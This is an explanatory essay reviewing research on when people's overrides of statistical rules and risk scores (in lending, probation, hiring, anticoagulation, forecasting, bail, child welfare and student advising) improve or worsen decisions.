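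A high *k* may also mean that the rule needs changing for everyone. About 95 of the 941 applicants whom the officer did not flag will default. If a default costs more than about 8.9 times the profit on a good loan, the bank loses money on this group too, and it should raise the formula's cut-off instead of relying on the officer. The officer's flags are therefore useful on their own only when *k* is between about 3.2 and 8.9. Once the bank has set the cut-off for the right *k*, the general cost of defaults is no longer a reason to refuse a particular applicant. The officer needs evidence about that person, or a reason why this loan would cost more than others if it failed, such as its size.

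Often the person can find out more before choosing. In Pauker and Kassirer's analysis, a doctor should order a test before deciding on treatment when the probability of disease falls between two thresholds. Similarly, the loan officer could telephone the 59 flagged applicants. If a call always settled the matter, the calls would prevent the 14 defaults without turning away any good borrower. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the calls would be worthwhile as long as each cost less than about a quarter as much as a mistake.

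### Entering the dissent into the formula

The officer's flags help predict default even when they don't justify a refusal. Flagged applicants default 24% of the time, compared with 10% for the others. The lender can therefore add the flag to the formula as another variable, with 1 for a flag and 0 for none, and weight it by how well it predicts default. Dawes and colleagues would use the signs that clinicians record in the same way.

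In this example a flag multiplies the odds of default by about 2.8. Suppose this holds for every applicant and *k* is 5, so the bank should refuse anyone whose risk is above 17%. A flag raises a strong applicant's risk from 3% to about 8%, and the bank still lends. It raises a weaker applicant's risk from 10% to about 24%, and the bank refuses, whereas an override would have treated both applicants the same way.

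The bank can soon collect enough dissents to fit a weight if it pools them all, as the clinic could pool its staff's exceptions. But the formula would then assign the ruined shopkeeper the same 24% risk as someone the officer merely disliked. To avoid this, the officer could record documented events separately from general impressions. If the nine exceptions were all recorded as documented events and the 50 ordinary applicants as general impressions, the refitted formula would refuse the nine and give the impressions no weight, and correct decisions would rise to 900.

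Real reasons will not be so easy to sort, and the fitted weight may be close to zero, as measured insight usually is in the lens model. A dissent is more likely to get a meaningful weight when the judge knows something the model doesn't. Dawes and colleagues cite a 1990 business study by Blattberg and Hoch in which managers had inside information that the models lacked. Blattberg and Hoch recommended a forecast that was "50% model and 50% manager".

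To estimate the weight, the bank has to see how many flagged applicants repay, which it can't do if it refuses them all. It could lend to a random sample of them and accept some extra defaults. That is affordable when the loans are small, but a similar experiment is hard to defend in medicine, where a mistake could kill a patient.

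## How often experts find exceptions that are not there

Few organisations have run such an experiment, but researchers can still compare experts' overrides with what happened afterwards. In a 1989 article in *Science*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed early studies in which clinicians saw a formula's conclusion and could accept it or change it. They concluded that clinicians given this choice find too many exceptions, change more right answers than wrong ones, and would do better to leave the formula's conclusions alone.

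One of the studies used the Goldberg Rule, which classifies psychiatric patients as neurotic or psychotic from a personality questionnaire. It adds the scores on three scales, subtracts the scores on two others and compares the result with a cut-off. The rule was right about 70% of the time. Judges who received it could follow or ignore it in each case, and none of them was as accurate as the rule.

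In another study, Leli and Filskov (1984) asked clinicians to identify progressive brain dysfunction from the results of intelligence tests. A rule fitted to earlier patients was right in 83% of new cases. Without the rule, inexperienced clinicians were right in 63% and experienced ones in 58%. Seeing the rule's output raised accuracy to 68% for the inexperienced clinicians and 75% for the experienced ones, but both groups would have done better by always following it. Even with the output, the experienced clinicians made eight more errors per 100 cases than the rule did. If they changed its answer in 20 of those cases, for example, they were right in 6 and wrong in 14.

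These experiments were a poor test of broken-leg exceptions. The clinicians worked from the same test results as the rule and never met the patients, so they could not discover a decisive fact that the rule lacked. When they disagreed with the rule, they were only weighing the same results differently. Dawes, Faust and Meehl also thought clinicians might beat the rule if they overrode it more sparingly, though nobody had yet studied this properly. Better evidence comes from professionals who meet the people they assess and can look into their circumstances.

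### Federal supervision in the United States

Federal probation officers in the United States supervise people who are serving a sentence in the community or have recently left prison. Using the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, the officer scores each person on 15 items, on matters such as criminal history, employment and drug use. The total, from 0 to 18 points, places the person in one of four risk levels, which guide how closely officers supervise them. An officer who thinks the score puts someone at the wrong level can change it if a supervisor approves. Under judicial policy, such overrides should be relatively rare.

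*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) studied 259,571 people whom officers first assessed between 2012 and 2017, and checked whether police arrested them for a new offence within two years. Officers had overridden the score for 27,480 people (10.6%), and about 99% of these overrides raised the person's risk level. The table groups the people whose scores were overridden first by the level their score gave them and then by the level their officer chose.

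| Risk level | Rearrest rate, by score | Rearrest rate, by officer's choice | People, by score | People, by officer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0% | 9.7% | 12,766 | 175 |
| Low/moderate | 18.7% | 7.5% | 9,452 | 5,503 |
| Moderate | 27.9% | 16.9% | 5,229 | 4,801 |
| High | 18.2% | 16.9% | 33 | 17,001 |

Before the overrides, the scores separated these people well. Those who scored moderate were rearrested at four times the rate of those who scored low, and only 33 people scored high. After the overrides, people at the high level were rearrested at the same rate as people at the moderate level, and the AUC for the whole group fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

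In 13,228 of the overrides, the officer gave an individual reason, and for these discretionary overrides the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.63. Most of the others followed a written policy that allowed officers to raise the level of anyone convicted of a sex offence. For these, the AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.51, which is hardly better than guessing. Officers had put 93% of these people at the high level, although rearrest rates ranged from 6.5% for those with low scores to 25% for those with moderate scores.

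The sex offender policy was in effect a second rule that nobody had fitted to outcomes. Its supporters assumed that a general tool could not predict reoffending by this group. Later research found that it could, and that many sex offenders had lower rearrest rates than other people under supervision. The policy was also a precaution: officers were supposed to start sex offenders at the top level, then lower it for those who proved not to be dangerous. The federal courts have since changed the policy, and officers must now finish a background investigation before they assign a level. Because the policy covered a whole category of people, its failure is weak evidence about how well officers judge individuals. The discretionary overrides, which did less damage, are better evidence of that.

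A fall in AUC does not by itself prove that the officers were wrong, because the AUC here compares overridden people only with each other. If officers had correctly recognised all 27,480 as highly dangerous and moved them all to the top level, every override would have been right, but the AUC would have been 0.5 because everyone would have had the same level. A better test would compare people whose level the officers raised with people who had similar scores and kept their level.

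In *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten made this comparison in 2016 for 58,524 people and followed each for one year.

| Level by score | Rearrest rate, level unchanged | Rearrest rate, moved to high | Violent arrests, level unchanged | Violent arrests, moved to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
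| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| High | 32.0% | – | 8.7% | – |

After meeting them and reading their files, officers moved 1,272 people from the low level to the high one. If these people had been as risky as those with high scores, police would have rearrested about 407 of them within the year. If they had been no different from other people with low scores, police would have rearrested about 51. Police actually rearrested about 53, so the people the officers moved were about as likely to be rearrested as those they left at the low level.

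The result was much the same for discretionary overrides. At the three lower levels, people with these overrides had rearrest rates of 3%, 13% and 19%, compared with 4%, 11% and 21% for those whose level stayed the same. One small group did look like genuine exceptions. Officers raised the level of 285 low-scoring people mainly because of severe mental illness or persistent violence, and 8% of them were rearrested, twice the usual rate for low scores. But the 2020 study, which sorted the reasons somewhat differently, found a much weaker pattern. Over two years, 8.2% of the comparable group were rearrested, against 7.0% of all low-scoring people with overrides.

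The two studies overlap, because the people in the smaller one were assessed during the period the larger one covers. In the larger study, Cohen and colleagues also matched 25,180 people who had overrides with the same number of people without overrides who had similar scores, ages and backgrounds. Among people at the same final level of supervision, those placed there by an override had less than half the odds of rearrest.

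### Counting the same fact twice

Officers had to explain their discretionary overrides in writing, and Cohen and colleagues could classify the reasons in 11,502 cases. The most common was a drug or alcohol problem, given in 25% of cases. Others were mental health problems (14%), failure to comply with supervision (12%), a violent history (12%) and criminal history (10%). More than half of the reasons concerned things the tool already scores, such as drug use, criminal history, employment and bad company.

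An officer who raises someone's level for such a reason is double counting, or giving extra weight to a fact the score already includes. Suppose one in ten people without a drug problem reoffends, and a drug problem doubles the odds. The odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, so the risk is about 18%. A score that includes drug use already reflects this. An officer who doubles the odds again because of the drug problem will put the risk at about 31%. The mistake is hard to see because the drug problem is real and relevant. A broken leg is different because the cinema equation doesn't include injuries.

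Giving extra weight to a fact the tool already scores can be justified. A tool that gives one point for a drug problem scores a man who has overdosed three times this year the same as someone with a much milder habit. Many officers seem to have had this in mind, since they wrote at length about long addictions and refused treatment. But if the tool gave too little weight to severe addiction, the people they singled out should have had more arrests than others with the same score, and raising those people's risk levels should have improved the tool's predictions. In fact, discretionary overrides as a whole made the predictions worse.

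Some overrides were not predictions of crime. Officers cited electronic location monitoring in 9% of the discretionary cases, and others mentioned collecting fines. Both make more work for the officer, who may have raised the risk level just to match the time the case would take. Counting these overrides as failed predictions would be unfair, but they still leave the person with a misleading risk level.

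In a further 36% of discretionary overrides, officers gave reasons that a written policy already covered, such as mental illness or a sex offence. They could have ticked a box but wrote a long account instead. Cohen and colleagues suspect the officers felt that a box left no room for their professional judgment. A detailed account may well make an exception look stronger to the officer who writes it and the supervisor who approves it, even when it does not improve the prediction.

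### Why most overrides go upward

The same pattern appears with other tools and in other places. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) covered 40,539 people in Ontario, and *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2023) covered 597 young people in Québec. In both studies, more than 90% of overrides raised the risk level. In *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018), however, 144 of 237 overrides lowered it.

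| Study | People | Share overridden | Overrides that raised the level | Effect on prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2020 | 259,571 | 10.6% | 99% | Worse |
| Orton and colleagues | 40,539 | 15.4% | 94% | Generally worse |
| Guay and Parent | 3,646 | 6.5% | 39% | Worse |
| Parent and colleagues | 597 | 32.5% | 93% | No improvement |

Developers of such tools have suggested that people should override no more than 10% of assessments, and perhaps only 2% or 3%. Three of the four groups in the table exceeded 10%.

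Officers have an obvious reason to err toward higher levels. If an officer leaves someone at a low level and that person commits a serious crime, the officer may have to explain the decision to a supervisor or the press, but nobody is likely to investigate a year of unnecessary office visits. Many federal officers also believed that sex offenders were untreatable and that it was best to err on the side of caution.

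The harm a missed offender may do is a reason to change the cut-off for everyone, as with the bank's loans. It cannot justify overriding the rule for these 1,272 people but not for the thousands of others with the same risk.

In Guay and Parent's sample, most overrides lowered the risk level, and the AUC for people with overrides still fell, so excessive caution is not the whole explanation either. They also report that upward and downward overrides produced different results, which a study that pools the two can hide. We cannot tell from the federal data how good downward overrides are. In the 2016 study, for instance, officers lowered only 20 people from moderate to low/moderate. Two of them were rearrested, about the usual rate for the lower level, but 20 cases are too few to prove much.

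*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) is the broadest summary, covering 21 studies of eight tools for adults and young people. In the studies that analysed people with overrides separately, the pooled AUC was 0.674 before the override (95% confidence interval 0.638 to 0.711) and 0.593 afterwards (0.540 to 0.646). Since an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, the overrides removed almost half of the tools' advantage over chance. According to Cohen and colleagues, however, a 2015 study of 11,008 young people in Ohio found only a small drop, which was not statistically significant. None of the studies described here found that overrides made a tool more accurate.

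### Could the officers have been right after all?

Closer supervision might itself have prevented crimes. Officers in the 2016 study contacted low-scoring people 1.1 times a month if their level stayed the same, and 3.1 times if an override had moved them to the high level. Probation offices also paid for treatment for 55% of low-scoring people with overrides, compared with 10% of those without. If these people really were dangerous and the extra attention kept them out of trouble, a successful override would look like a false exception.

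Cohen and colleagues reply that people with overrides had an overall rearrest rate of 15.0% whether grouped by their original levels or their new ones. This does not answer the objection, because regrouping the same people cannot change how many of them police arrested, and we cannot tell from the total what would have happened with less supervision.

A better reply is that if the people moved from low to high in the 2016 study had really been high-risk, supervision would have had to cut their rearrest rate from 32% to about 4%. People with high scores got slightly more contact, 3.3 times a month, and about half of them got treatment, yet 32% of them were still rearrested. Supervision would also have had to bring the other two groups' rearrest rates down almost exactly to those of people with similar scores and less supervision, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

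A smaller effect of the extra attention is harder to rule out. Perhaps the true risk of the low-scoring group was 6%, and the attention reduced it to 4%. The officers would then have detected a real difference, though a much smaller one than a move to the high level implies. Cohen, Cook and Lowenkamp (2016) found in *The Supervision of Low-Risk Federal Offenders* that a federal policy of supervising low-risk people less closely had not compromised community safety. This is some evidence against such an effect, because it suggests that a few more contacts a month make little difference to people at that level. Still, the people whom officers worry about may respond differently, and treatment may do more than contacts. To find out, the courts would have to randomly assign people with proposed overrides to the old level or the new one.

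Officers may also use overrides to guard against rarer, more serious crimes than those that make up most arrests, as they probably do when they move a sex offender to the top level. In the 2016 study, though, overrides were no better at picking out people who were later arrested for violence. The 1,272 people moved from low to high had about 8 such arrests, the same rate as other people with low scores. With so few arrests, the true rate could have been twice as high, but not as high as the rate for people with high scores, which would have meant about 111 arrests.

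Sexual reoffending is rarer still, and the best evidence comes from Canada. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, followed sex offenders assessed with a general risk tool. During follow-up, 44% committed some new offence, 12% a violent one and 3.7% a sexual one. The tool's AUC was 0.77 for any offence and 0.74 for both violent and sexual offences, so it predicted the crimes officers fear most nearly as well as it predicted reoffending in general. Overrides made its predictions worse, especially for sex offenders, because assessors raised these offenders' risk levels too much. They also relied on characteristics unrelated to risk.

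The authorities may reasonably decide to supervise all sex offenders closely because a new sexual offence would do so much harm. It would be clearer to give that reason than to record them all as high-risk. Officers with limited time would still need the original scores to decide whom to watch most carefully.

Arrest records, however, are a poor measure of crime. Many offences, especially sexual ones, go unreported, and police do not solve many of those that are reported. Random gaps in the records would make both the score and the officers' judgment look less accurate, yet the score still separated people well. But the gaps may not be random, because the tool counts past arrests, and people with long records may be more likely to be arrested again, partly because police already know them. An officer who correctly suspected that a man with a clean record was abusing a child would get no credit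 unless the man was arrested. The arrest data cannot rule out that officers detect some offenders who are never arrested, so it helps to look at fields with better measures of success.

### Hiring

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) used how long workers stayed, which employers usually know, to study hiring at 15 firms for the same kind of low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms gradually introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. The median worker stayed 99 days, often including several weeks of paid training, so early departures were expensive.

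Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. On average, the 445 managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with hires who stayed 6% to 7% less time, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers made exceptions only because they had noticed something the test missed, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers.

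Exceptions also reduced the benefit of the test. At locations with an average exception rate, workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 26% longer than those hired before. At locations where the rate was one standard deviation higher, the gain was about 9%.

This study's data do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned down the job would appear to have made exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues therefore adjusted for local labour markets and the mix of applicants, and averaged each manager's record over many rounds of hiring. They also looked at high scorers whom a firm passed over at first but hired later. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed roughly 14% longer than that applicant, and yellows roughly 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate is too imprecise to be strong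 evidence.

Managers who made more exceptions did not get more productive workers, judging by output per hour, which the firms recorded for about a quarter of the hires. This is evidence against the possibility that managers gave up some length of service to get higher productivity, and it makes it more likely that many of the exceptions were mistakes. But the comparison is between managers, so it does not show that every exception was a mistake. A manager who made only a few may have chosen them well, just as a subset of judges in a study of court decisions did better than an algorithm.

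### Medicine

*Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2022) examines how doctors decide whether to prescribe blood thinners for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes strokes about five times as likely. Blood thinners such as warfarin prevent about two-thirds of these strokes but more than double the risk of major bleeding, so a wrong decision can be fatal. Since 2006, guidelines have advised doctors to use a simple score called CHADS2 to help them decide. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a previous stroke.

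The study covered nearly 5,800 physicians and 113,000 newly diagnosed patients in the US health system for veterans. Abaluck and colleagues searched the physicians' notes for their first mention of the score, to separate ignorance of the guideline from disagreement with it. Before that mention, physicians treated about half of their patients, almost regardless of their scores. Afterwards, they prescribed somewhat less often to patients with low scores and slightly more often to patients with high ones, but still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases.

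To judge whether these departures were wise, Abaluck and colleagues applied machine learning to eight randomised trials of blood thinners. They estimated how much different kinds of patients benefit, including differences that the score leaves out. The drug lowered the chance of a stroke by about 6 percentage points for patients near the top of the range of benefit and by about 3 points for those near the bottom. If physicians had private information about these differences, they would have treated the patients with more to gain. Most of their departures did not fit that pattern, and overall they chose patients about as well as a random procedure would have.

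Abaluck and colleagues estimate that if the physicians had treated the same number of patients but always chosen those with the highest scores, they would have prevented 14% more strokes for each bleed the drug caused. A better guideline that used everything the researchers had learned from the trials would have prevented 22% more, or 24% in another version of *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*. Just making every physician aware of the existing score would have prevented about 1% more.

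These estimates come from a simulation and rest on two assumptions. The first is that the drug works for veterans as it did for patients in the trials. Estimates from some of the trials did predict the results of others, which gives this assumption some support. The second is that physicians were not acting on relevant facts missing from the trial data. If they were, some departures from the guideline may have been genuine broken-leg exceptions, for example when a doctor knew that a patient fell every week or would never take the pills reliably. When Abaluck and colleagues added information from the medical records that predicts falls, bleeding and missed doses, it explained very little of the physicians' choices. But records leave out some of what a doctor learns in the consulting room. Some patients also refuse warfarin, and a doctor who respected that choice would appear to have departed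 from the guideline.

A Swedish study gives another reason not to blame every departure from guidelines on ignorance. *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* compares how closely patients followed 63 guidelines about medication. Patients who were doctors or close relatives of doctors followed them 3.8 percentage points less often than similar patients without that access to expertise, who followed them 54.4% of the time. The patients with access had good advice and good reason to want the right treatment. They may have known when a guideline did not suit them, or they may have been overconfident. The study cannot be used to determine which, because, as Abaluck and colleagues point out, it does not directly link adherence to health outcomes.

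### Sales forecasts

Company planners have a better record than probation officers. In many firms a computer forecasts the sales of each product and planners adjust the figure, often because they expect something exceptional, such as a promotion. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* examines more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies and finds that adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of them. A later paper by Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, *Forecast value added in demand planning*, is less favourable. It combines about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and finds that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products.

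In the four companies, larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it. A planner who doubles a forecast probably has a definite reason, such as a large order that the computer has no record of. A change of a few per cent is more likely to reflect a vague feeling that the figure looks wrong. The same planner may therefore be good at recognising real exceptions and still lose much of the resulting gain in accuracy by making small corrections.

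Upward adjustments were also much less likely to improve a forecast than downward ones, perhaps because planners hoped for strong sales. Probation officers, too, made most of their changes upward, but for them a higher figure meant more danger. If the planners erred out of hope and the officers out of fear, then false exceptions can be optimistic or pessimistic, depending on what the person making them wants or fears.

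## Which people and conditions produce good overrides

Most of these studies found that overrides did harm on average, but a few people may still override well. The best place to look for them is where many decision-makers use the same rule on similar cases. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found such a place in the bail courts of a large mid-Atlantic US city (*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 2023; final version published in 2025).

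### The bail study

The study covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges decided whether to release each defendant until the case ended. By law they could consider only the risk of misconduct, which means a missed court date or a new arrest. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on both risks and recommended detention for the 16% with the highest score for a new arrest. The judges disagreed with the algorithm in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the people it would have released and releasing 54% of those it would have detained.

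A judge may override the algorithm because the judge thinks the court should release more people in general, or because this defendant seems safer or more dangerous than the score implies. Only the second kind of override tests whether the judge can recognise exceptions. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 85% with the lowest scores. A judge who accepted the algorithm's ranking and only moved the cut-off would do as well as the algorithm in this comparison, but no better.

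Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. Suppose a judge and an algorithm each choose 85 of the same 100 defendants to release, and 78 people are on both lists. The court can count how many of the judge's other seven miss a court date or commit a crime, but it can't do this for the algorithm's other seven because they are in jail. Estimating their risk from people with similar scores whom other judges released would be misleading, because those judges may have picked the safer ones. Without further assumptions, the data are consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

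Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the court's system for assigning cases. Judges worked in rotating shifts, so people arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random, and every judge saw a similar mix of defendants. If one judge had released everyone below a certain score, the misconduct rate among those people would have been the true rate for all defendants below that score. Few judges were that lenient, but many came close. For defendants below each cut-off score, the researchers plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They could then estimate how the algorithm would have done at every release rate the judges had chosen.

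At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, or about 300 extra offences a year. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than they would have by releasing people at random. Of the people the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if all defendants had been released.

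The comparison with chance is the weakest of these results because it depends heavily on the cutoff the researchers chose. In other versions of the analysis, the share of judges who did worse than chance ranged from 41% to 92%. The share who did worse than the algorithm varied much less, from 87% to 98%. It was 94% when the researchers counted only arrests for violence, and 91% when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. The judges' poor results therefore can't be explained by a willingness to accept more missed court dates in order to prevent serious crimes.

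### What set the skilled judges apart

The differences between judges were not just luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and performance in the first half predicted performance in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise. They could not reliably tell whether any particular judge beat the algorithm, so they classed judges as skilled if their estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This definition is generous enough that some of the skilled group probably did worse than the algorithm.

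| | Skilled group | Other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 7,909 | 29,946 |
| Misconduct compared with the algorithm | −1.5 points | +3.5 points |
| Change in chance of release for an out-of-state address | −3.3 points | −9.1 points |
| Change in chance of release for a violent charge involving an adult | −4.4 points | −2.0 points |
| Change in release rate after a vivid violent case | +0.2 points | −5.6 points |

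The first comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the researchers sorted the judges by the same results they then compared. But the two groups also behaved differently, which gives some idea of where the skill came from.

The skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the less skilled judges, and for people with similar scores, so greater restraint does not explain their better results. Both groups also gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm uses. The researchers built a model of each group's usual decisions from those facts alone. The less skilled judges did worse than their model, as people usually do, but the skilled judges did better than theirs. In the terms of the lens model, the skilled judges had enough insight to make up for their inconsistency, and that insight must have come largely from private information.

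Before the hearing, each judge read a report that contained much of that information and included facts the algorithm ignored. The less skilled judges were much more reluctant to release people from out of state, although an out-of-state address was a weak predictor of misconduct. They gave less weight to a violent charge involving an adult, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the skilled ones put less weight on race and more on mental health, drug use and money. But the coded facts from the reports explained little of the skilled judges' advantage when the researchers added them to their models. We know roughly what kind of information the skilled judges valued, but not how they used it to pick out the right people.

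The skilled judges may also have prevented some misconduct instead of predicting it. They were 9 percentage points more likely than the other judges to require treatment for drug or alcohol problems, 13 points more likely to order supervision, and 10 points less likely to demand money bail. If treatment and supervision reduce misconduct, they explain part of these judges' success, and the judges were worse at spotting exceptions than their results suggest.

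The judges also differed in how they reacted to vivid events. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a person arrested for a homicide, rape or other serious violent crime while awaiting trial on an earlier charge. Over the next four shifts, judges' release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points, then returned to their usual level. The case gave them almost no information about the next defendant, and a different judge had usually made the earlier decision to release. The fall was 10 points for non-white defendants and close to zero for white ones. Misconduct among the people they released did not measurably fall. The less skilled judges accounted for the whole reaction, although the difference between them and the more skilled judges narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

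A memorable case can make people feel they have information the rule leaves out when they don't. A judge who detains someone the day after hearing about a murder may sincerely believe that this defendant is different, but the news has only changed the judge's state of mind and added nothing to the defendant's file.

Judges with more years on the bench than the median were only 0.7 percentage points more likely to be in the skilled group, though with just 62 judges, a moderate link is still possible. Angelova and colleagues found no clear explanation for who was skilled, but they think judges would benefit from regular feedback on the people they had released. Experience may be so weakly linked to skill because judges can make thousands of decisions with very little feedback. They never learn what the people they detained would have done, and when police rearrest someone they released, the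 new case usually goes to a colleague. The only trait with a statistically significant link to skill was a past career in the police. Judges with that background were 25 points less likely to be in the skilled group, but the researchers tested eight traits, so this link could be a coincidence.

How many people can beat a rule also depends on the rule. The city's algorithm was a simple points system. When the researchers replaced it with a machine-learning model that used the same facts, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

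### When the score itself is wrong

People may be more useful for catching a broken rule than for improving a working one. Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that summarised a family's official records in a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault made the tool misread some records, often entering a zero in place of a prior contact or other history. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

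When the screen showed a wrong score, the workers' decisions matched the correct score more closely. Among calls that showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and only about 30% of the others. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high than scores that were too low, except at the top of the scale, where a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66% of all calls shown with these top scores, but 57% of those shown with them by mistake. The workers did not simply ignore the tool, since the share of the highest-risk calls that they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after it was introduced.

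A faulty input is much like a broken leg, because anyone can confirm it without a theory about families. If the tool has recorded no earlier placements in care and the file lists two, a worker only has to open the file to see the error. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well because they could still see the original records and had learned to read them before the tool existed. A worker who saw only the score could not have corrected it, and one trained after the tool arrived might not have known how. But such a fault affects many cases at once, so the county also had to repair the tool, and did.

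The study shows that people who can see the evidence for themselves can limit the damage from a bad score, but not that they can tell when a score is bad. The workers could have produced this result without noticing any errors. Someone who read the file and never looked at the score would also have investigated more of the underestimated calls, because the correct score comes from the same file.

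The study also does not show that the workers were accurate, because the correct score is only a prediction and a decision that agrees with it may still be wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests the workers were right to be concerned. But the social workers who offered the services may have been influenced by the same family history, and nobody knows what happened to the children whose cases were not investigated. The study did not measure harm to children or test whether the workers would have done better than a tool that worked.

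### How people explain a disagreement

The Allegheny data record decisions but not the reasons for them. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, to study workers' reasons. In the meetings, small teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment and decided which to investigate. Randomly chosen teams could look up a risk score after their first discussion and were supposed to take it into account.

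The score changed the decision in only two cases, both times from closing a report to following it up. When the score agreed with the team, nobody questioned it. The teams called scores in the middle of the range useless. When a score contradicted them, they looked for something wrong with it and rarely reconsidered their own view. One caseworker said, "it doesn't really actually change my mind".

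Some of the caseworkers' objections were sound. The tool did not use the report under discussion, so it could not account for a child's fresh injury or a parent's recent relapse. Caseworkers had this information, which often concerned the event that had prompted the call. Other objections were guesses. One caseworker thought a family's score was low because its only history was a single drink-driving charge, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records. Few of the caseworkers knew how the tool worked, and some had not read the training materials, so they could not tell which facts it lacked and which it had already counted.

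Eiermann and colleagues did not test whether the decisions were right. From the outside, the Colorado teams look much like the Allegheny workers, since both often departed from the score. Departing from it protects families when the score is wrong, but when the score is right and the team is mistaken, the team loses a useful warning. Colorado's practice of having teams form a view before they see the score is still worth copying, because it kept their opinions independent of the score and made any disagreement clear afterwards.

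### Advisers and their students

An adviser who talks to a student several times a year can learn things that no official record contains. *Discretion in the Loop* examines this kind of knowledge at Georgia State University, which took part in a randomised trial of intensive advising. Specially trained advisers met regularly with their students and used software that flagged those at risk. After six years, their students' graduation rate was 7% higher than that of students with ordinary advisers.

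The trial shows that the programme as a whole worked, but not that the advisers' judgment was the reason. To look for signs of judgment, the researchers paired students whose records were nearly identical and swapped the advisers' actions within pairs. If advisers had relied only on the records, and their actions had had no effect, the swapped actions should have predicted later grades and enrolment as well as the real ones did. For five of the 20 kinds of action, the real actions were better predictors. Those five kinds made up about two-thirds of the advisers' actions.

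This is a necessary but not sufficient condition for expert use of private information. Three of the five actions were associated with worse results. The advisers' notes suggest that this was because they had singled out students in trouble, such as those who kept missing appointments, but the numbers alone are also consistent with advice that did harm. Advice on next term's schedule was associated with staying enrolled, probably in part because students who ask for a schedule already intend to come back. The software's risk scores were not available, so nobody could check whether the advisers had overruled them.

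The notes do contain some convincing cases. One student had a medical condition that made it hard to walk far, so an adviser chose classes in nearby buildings. Like the professor's broken leg, the condition was a plain fact with an obvious consequence, and it was missing from the data. But the adviser did not need to dispute any prediction about the student. People can use private information to decide what help someone needs even when the risk estimate is correct, and this may be a more common use than reversing a forecast.

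Such conversations take time, and each adviser in the programme had about 150 students, half the university's usual number. Ten other institutions took part in the trial, and none saw a significant benefit. Many had trouble keeping advisers, and some never put central parts of the programme in place. An organisation that adopts a score to employ fewer people may lose the private information that would have justified letting staff override the score.

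### Earning the right to override

An organisation can't identify the people who override well by their experience or their confidence in their own reasons, so it has to look at their results. It can keep Meehl's count of how often claimed exceptions prove right separately for each person and level of confidence, and allow overrides only where the record is good enough.

Recording confidence matters because an overall hit rate doesn't show whether a judge is more accurate when certain. Suppose a judge proposes 200 overrides and is right in 102 of them. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, accepting them all adds only four correct decisions. But suppose the judge felt certain about 40 of the overrides and was right in 30. The judge had only a suspicion about the other 160 and was right in 72. Accepting just the 40 would add 20 correct decisions.

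The proposal's main limit is that it needs many cases with known outcomes. A judge who decided by coin toss would be right in at least 14 of 20 overrides about 6% of the time, so in a court of 62 such judges, three or four would appear skilled. A standard statistical test needs about 150 overrides to have an 80% chance of detecting skill in a judge whose true accuracy is 60%. The judges in the bail study averaged about 610 cases and 110 overrides each, which was enough to show that some of them had skill but not to identify reliably which ones.

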